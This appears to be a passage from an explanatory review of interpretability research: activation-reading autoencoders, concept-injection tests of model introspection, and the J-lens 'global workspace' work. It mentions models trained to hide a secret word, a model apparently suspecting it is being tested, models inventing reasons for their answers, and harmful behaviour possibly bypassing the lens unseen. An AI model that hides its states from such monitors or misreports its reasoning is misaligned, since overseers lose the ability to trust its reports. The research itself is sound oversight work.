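NLAs can still reveal information that a model does not provide when asked. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen3-8B identified a book's period, a blogger's age group and an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues used an NLA to describe how the activations of models trained to keep a word secret differed from those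 of the original model. The descriptions revealed the word in most cases.

### Asking a model whether it notices a change

An NLA describes an activation from outside the run that produced it. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether a model can report on its activations while it is using them, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). The experiment, called concept injection, works as follows:

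1. Record the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a vector for bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it notices one.
3. Add the vector to the activations while the model reads the question and answers.
4. Count a success if the model reports an injected thought before it has mentioned bread, and then names the concept correctly.

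In the last step, it matters whether the model reports the injection before or after it writes about bread. The vector tends to make the model write about bread, and the model could then infer from its own text that something was wrong. If it reports the injection first, it must have used something internal.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so its false alarm rate was probably below 3%. The vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. When Lindsey invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it had noticed nothing, which gave it another way to mention the injected concept, it still detected 18% of injections. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, only 2 of 50 trials looked like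 successes.

These results count against the claim by Herrewijnen and colleagues that models have no access to the process behind their outputs, but they don't show that a model can explain its answers. Noticing an injected vector is an artificial task, and researchers could check only whether the model detected the vector and named the right concept. The model also said that a thought felt "overly intense", which it may have made up.

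Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an ordinary explanation. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally replied that it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the vector for bread into the activations before the forced answer, the model tended to say it had meant the word. Injecting the vector after the answer did not have this effect, so the model's claim seems to have depended on its earlier activations. The same reply also included a made-up reason for having thought of bread.

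Later studies have reproduced the basic result. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a range of prompts, and concluded that the ability comes largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also discuss a replication in open models by Lederman and Mahowald, who found that a model can notice that something is unusual and still name the wrong concept. Detecting a change and identifying it seem to involve separate mechanisms.

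Models can also learn to detect injected concepts through training. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters detected the injected concept "volcano", which had not been in its training examples. As with Li and colleagues' explainers, a model that succeeds at the task it was trained on may not be able to explain its ordinary answers.

### What a model can put into words

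A model might describe some of its internal states well and others badly because only some of them are in a form it can report. In July 2026, Anthropic published evidence for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates what an activation disposes a model to say, now or later in the text. For each layer, they measured how a small change to the activation changes the final layer's vectors, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

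*J = average of (change in final-layer vector / change in activation)*

*word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × activation))*

*W* is the matrix that converts the final vector into logits, and *norm* is the model's usual rescaling. The logit lens is the same calculation without *J*. The J-lens links each vocabulary token to a direction in the activations, and the J-space consists of activations made up of a small number of these directions. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

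To test whether reports depend on this small part, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They split each concept's vector into the part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. When they swapped the inside part for that of another concept, such as rugby for soccer, the new word was among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder with equal strength had this effect in 5% of trials.

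Part of this difference follows from the method. The J-lens picks out the directions that make a model say a word, so removing them should leave little that has this effect. Questions that require an unstated step are a better test, because the word the researchers swap differs from the word they measure. The model answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answered 6 when the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space. Across 90 questions of this kind, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the remainder from affecting the J-space.

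Other experiments show that a model's report can draw on a different internal representation from the one that guides its writing, so the two can disagree. When researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

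Sonnet 4.5 can also break lines at the right width without any sign of a character count in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there and the model answered correctly. The question caused the model to put the count into a form it could report. Asking for an explanation can therefore produce the state that the explanation describes, even when the model was already using the information.

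This might help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, although its attribution graph showed no carrying. A model could hold the results of its steps in a form it can report, but not the method behind each step. The J-space experiments did not test this explanation.

The J-lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and it does not show how concepts relate to one another. Its results are mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers. The researchers warn that training could make a harmful behaviour automatic, so that it no longer passes through the J-space and the lens misses it.

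### Between self-explanation and mechanistic evidence

A model's report of an injected thought is a self-explanation, since the model writes it about its own state. It is unusual because the researcher planted the cause and can check the report against it. A J-lens readout belongs with the mechanistic methods because it is calculated from activations rather than written by a model. Like a probe, it shows only what is present in the activations. To learn whether that content has an effect, researchers have to change the activations and observe what happens.

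Trained explainers and NLAs fall between a model's ordinary stated reasons and direct evidence from inside the model. A modified copy of the model writes the text, and it can invent things as any language model can. But unlike ordinary stated reasons, the text comes from a model whose training checked its explanations against experiments or activations.

| Output | Produced by | What researchers can check it against |
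|---|---|---|
| Report of an injected thought | the model itself | the concept they injected |
| Trained explanation | a trained copy | the experiment it predicts |
| NLA description | a trained copy | the source text, or the effect of editing the description |
| J-lens readout | a fixed calculation | the effect of swapping directions |

Li and colleagues' explanations are easier to verify than an NLA's because each predicts the result of an experiment that a researcher can run. An NLA's claim that a model suspects it is being tested does not come with such an experiment, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. It becomes mechanistic evidence when an intervention confirms it, as the change from a rabbit to a mouse did for the planned rhyme.

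Even an accurate description of an activation may not show what caused an answer. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with questions that Qwen3-8B had answered wrongly after seeing a misleading hint. A judge read an NLA's description and decided whether the hint was responsible. The researchers determined the correct verdict by removing the hint. Performance on this task did not improve after the first 100 training steps or with any of their changes to the method. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other ways of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Removing a hint or document and running the model again is still the more reliable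 way to find out whether it changed an answer.
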